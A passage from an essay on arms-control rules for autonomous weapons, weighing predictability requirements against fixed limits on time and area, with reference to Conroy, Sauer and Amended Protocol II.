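Kate Conroy, who developed the idea of advance control directives under the name Devitt, raised a more basic objection at the international conference of the Red Cross and Red Crescent in October 2024. Conroy (2024) argued in *Spotlight Panel on Autonomous Weapons Systems* that "focusing on predictability is unlikely to reduce awful outcomes." She expects decision-makers to judge what is "predictable enough" subjectively, according to their military aims. She also thinks some of the most shocking AI-enabled harm to civilians in current wars was arguably planned in detail by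 people who stayed involved throughout, and the software did exactly what they asked.

Conroy is right that predictability does not make a weapon's use acceptable. The engineer who set her weapon to the sound of harvesters could predict its victims better than anyone. But Conroy's objection is about intended harm, and a predictability rule is meant to prevent unintended harm, such as the strike on the original harvester. Limits on time and area would do no better against an army that wants to kill farmers, because it could kill them within the first hour. The rule on distinction already prohibits such attacks, and states would have to enforce it. Conroy named no incidents and gave no figures, so her remarks do not show which kind of harm is more common.

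Her own proposals focus more on what commanders know about civilians. She thinks the easiest step is to strengthen the legal reviews that Article 36 already requires of states, and the hardest is to give commanders a detailed, real-time picture of civilian life around the weapon. In the valley, such a picture would have shown the farmers coming home, but it would have helped them only if the engineer's army could also have reached the weapon.

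### Fixed limits on time and area

A numerical limit is much easier to check than predictability. If 29 mines of one type all destroy themselves within 30 days, testers can be 95% confident that no more than 10% of that type will fail to do so. Checking the limit of one in a thousand takes about 3,000 mines without a failure, but testers can lay them all in the same field at the same time. They don't need to drive vehicles past the mines, because traffic doesn't affect the timer.

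A numerical limit also helps investigators, because they do not need to reconstruct what the engineer could have foreseen. If a weapon with a three-day limit fires on the nineteenth day, either its timer failed or somebody broke the rule. A timer also costs little, whereas good test ranges and real-time surveillance are easier for rich armies to afford. Conroy warns that regulators have to deal with both rich and poor users of these weapons.

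But a fixed limit ignores how accurate the weapon is. Suppose twenty civilian vehicles and no tanks use a road each day. A crude weapon that fires at one civilian vehicle in 100 has a 45% chance of hitting one within three days, by the same calculation as for the roadside weapon. A better weapon that fires at one in 10,000 has only a 6% chance within thirty days. A three-day limit would allow the crude weapon to wait three days but forbid the better one to wait thirty. A predictability rule could rank them correctly, but testers would need about 30,000 passes without a shot to establish the better weapon's error rate.

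Sauer argues that "quantifiable limits" of the kind used in nuclear arms control are impossible for autonomous weapons, because autonomy is a feature that many weapons share, not a category of weapon. He would instead write his three conditions for human control into a treaty. His argument is a good objection to limiting how many autonomous weapons a state may own, since nobody could say which ones to count. A limit on how long a weapon may run unsupervised avoids this problem because it could apply to a mine, a drone or a torpedo, whatever software it uses.

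Software makes a time limit easier to evade. An inspector may see a weapon set to 72 hours, and a soldier in the field may later change the setting to 720. The backup in Amended Protocol II is harder to evade because it depends on a component that runs out irreversibly. A battery that dies after four days ends the wait even if someone has changed the timer, but a drone with solar panels can recharge. Area limits have a similar weakness. A chain holds a moored mine in place, but a drone may rely on satellite navigation to stay inside its permitted area, and an enemy can jam or fake the signal.

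States can combine a fixed time limit with commanders' judgement. Under Amended Protocol II, an army may not lay a mine where it may be expected to cause excessive harm to civilians, even if the mine meets every deadline. A treaty on autonomous weapons could likewise set the longest permitted wait without supervision and leave commanders responsible for choosing a shorter one where harvests or refugees make it necessary. The maximum would limit the damage from a commander's bad forecast, but commanders could not assume that every wait within it was safe.

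States would still have to agree on how long the limit should be. Three days is far too long at a crossroads that refugees are about to reach, and it would make a mine like CAPTOR nearly useless in deep water, where there is almost nobody to protect. Setting different limits for different surroundings would help, as with the Protocol's fences, guards and timers. States could also count the time from when people lose control of the weapon, as the drafters did in 1907, so an army could keep a weapon on a road for as long as it kept watching that road. They would then have to define control strictly, or an officer could renew a hundred weapons each morning by pressing a button, without finding out who was using the roads.
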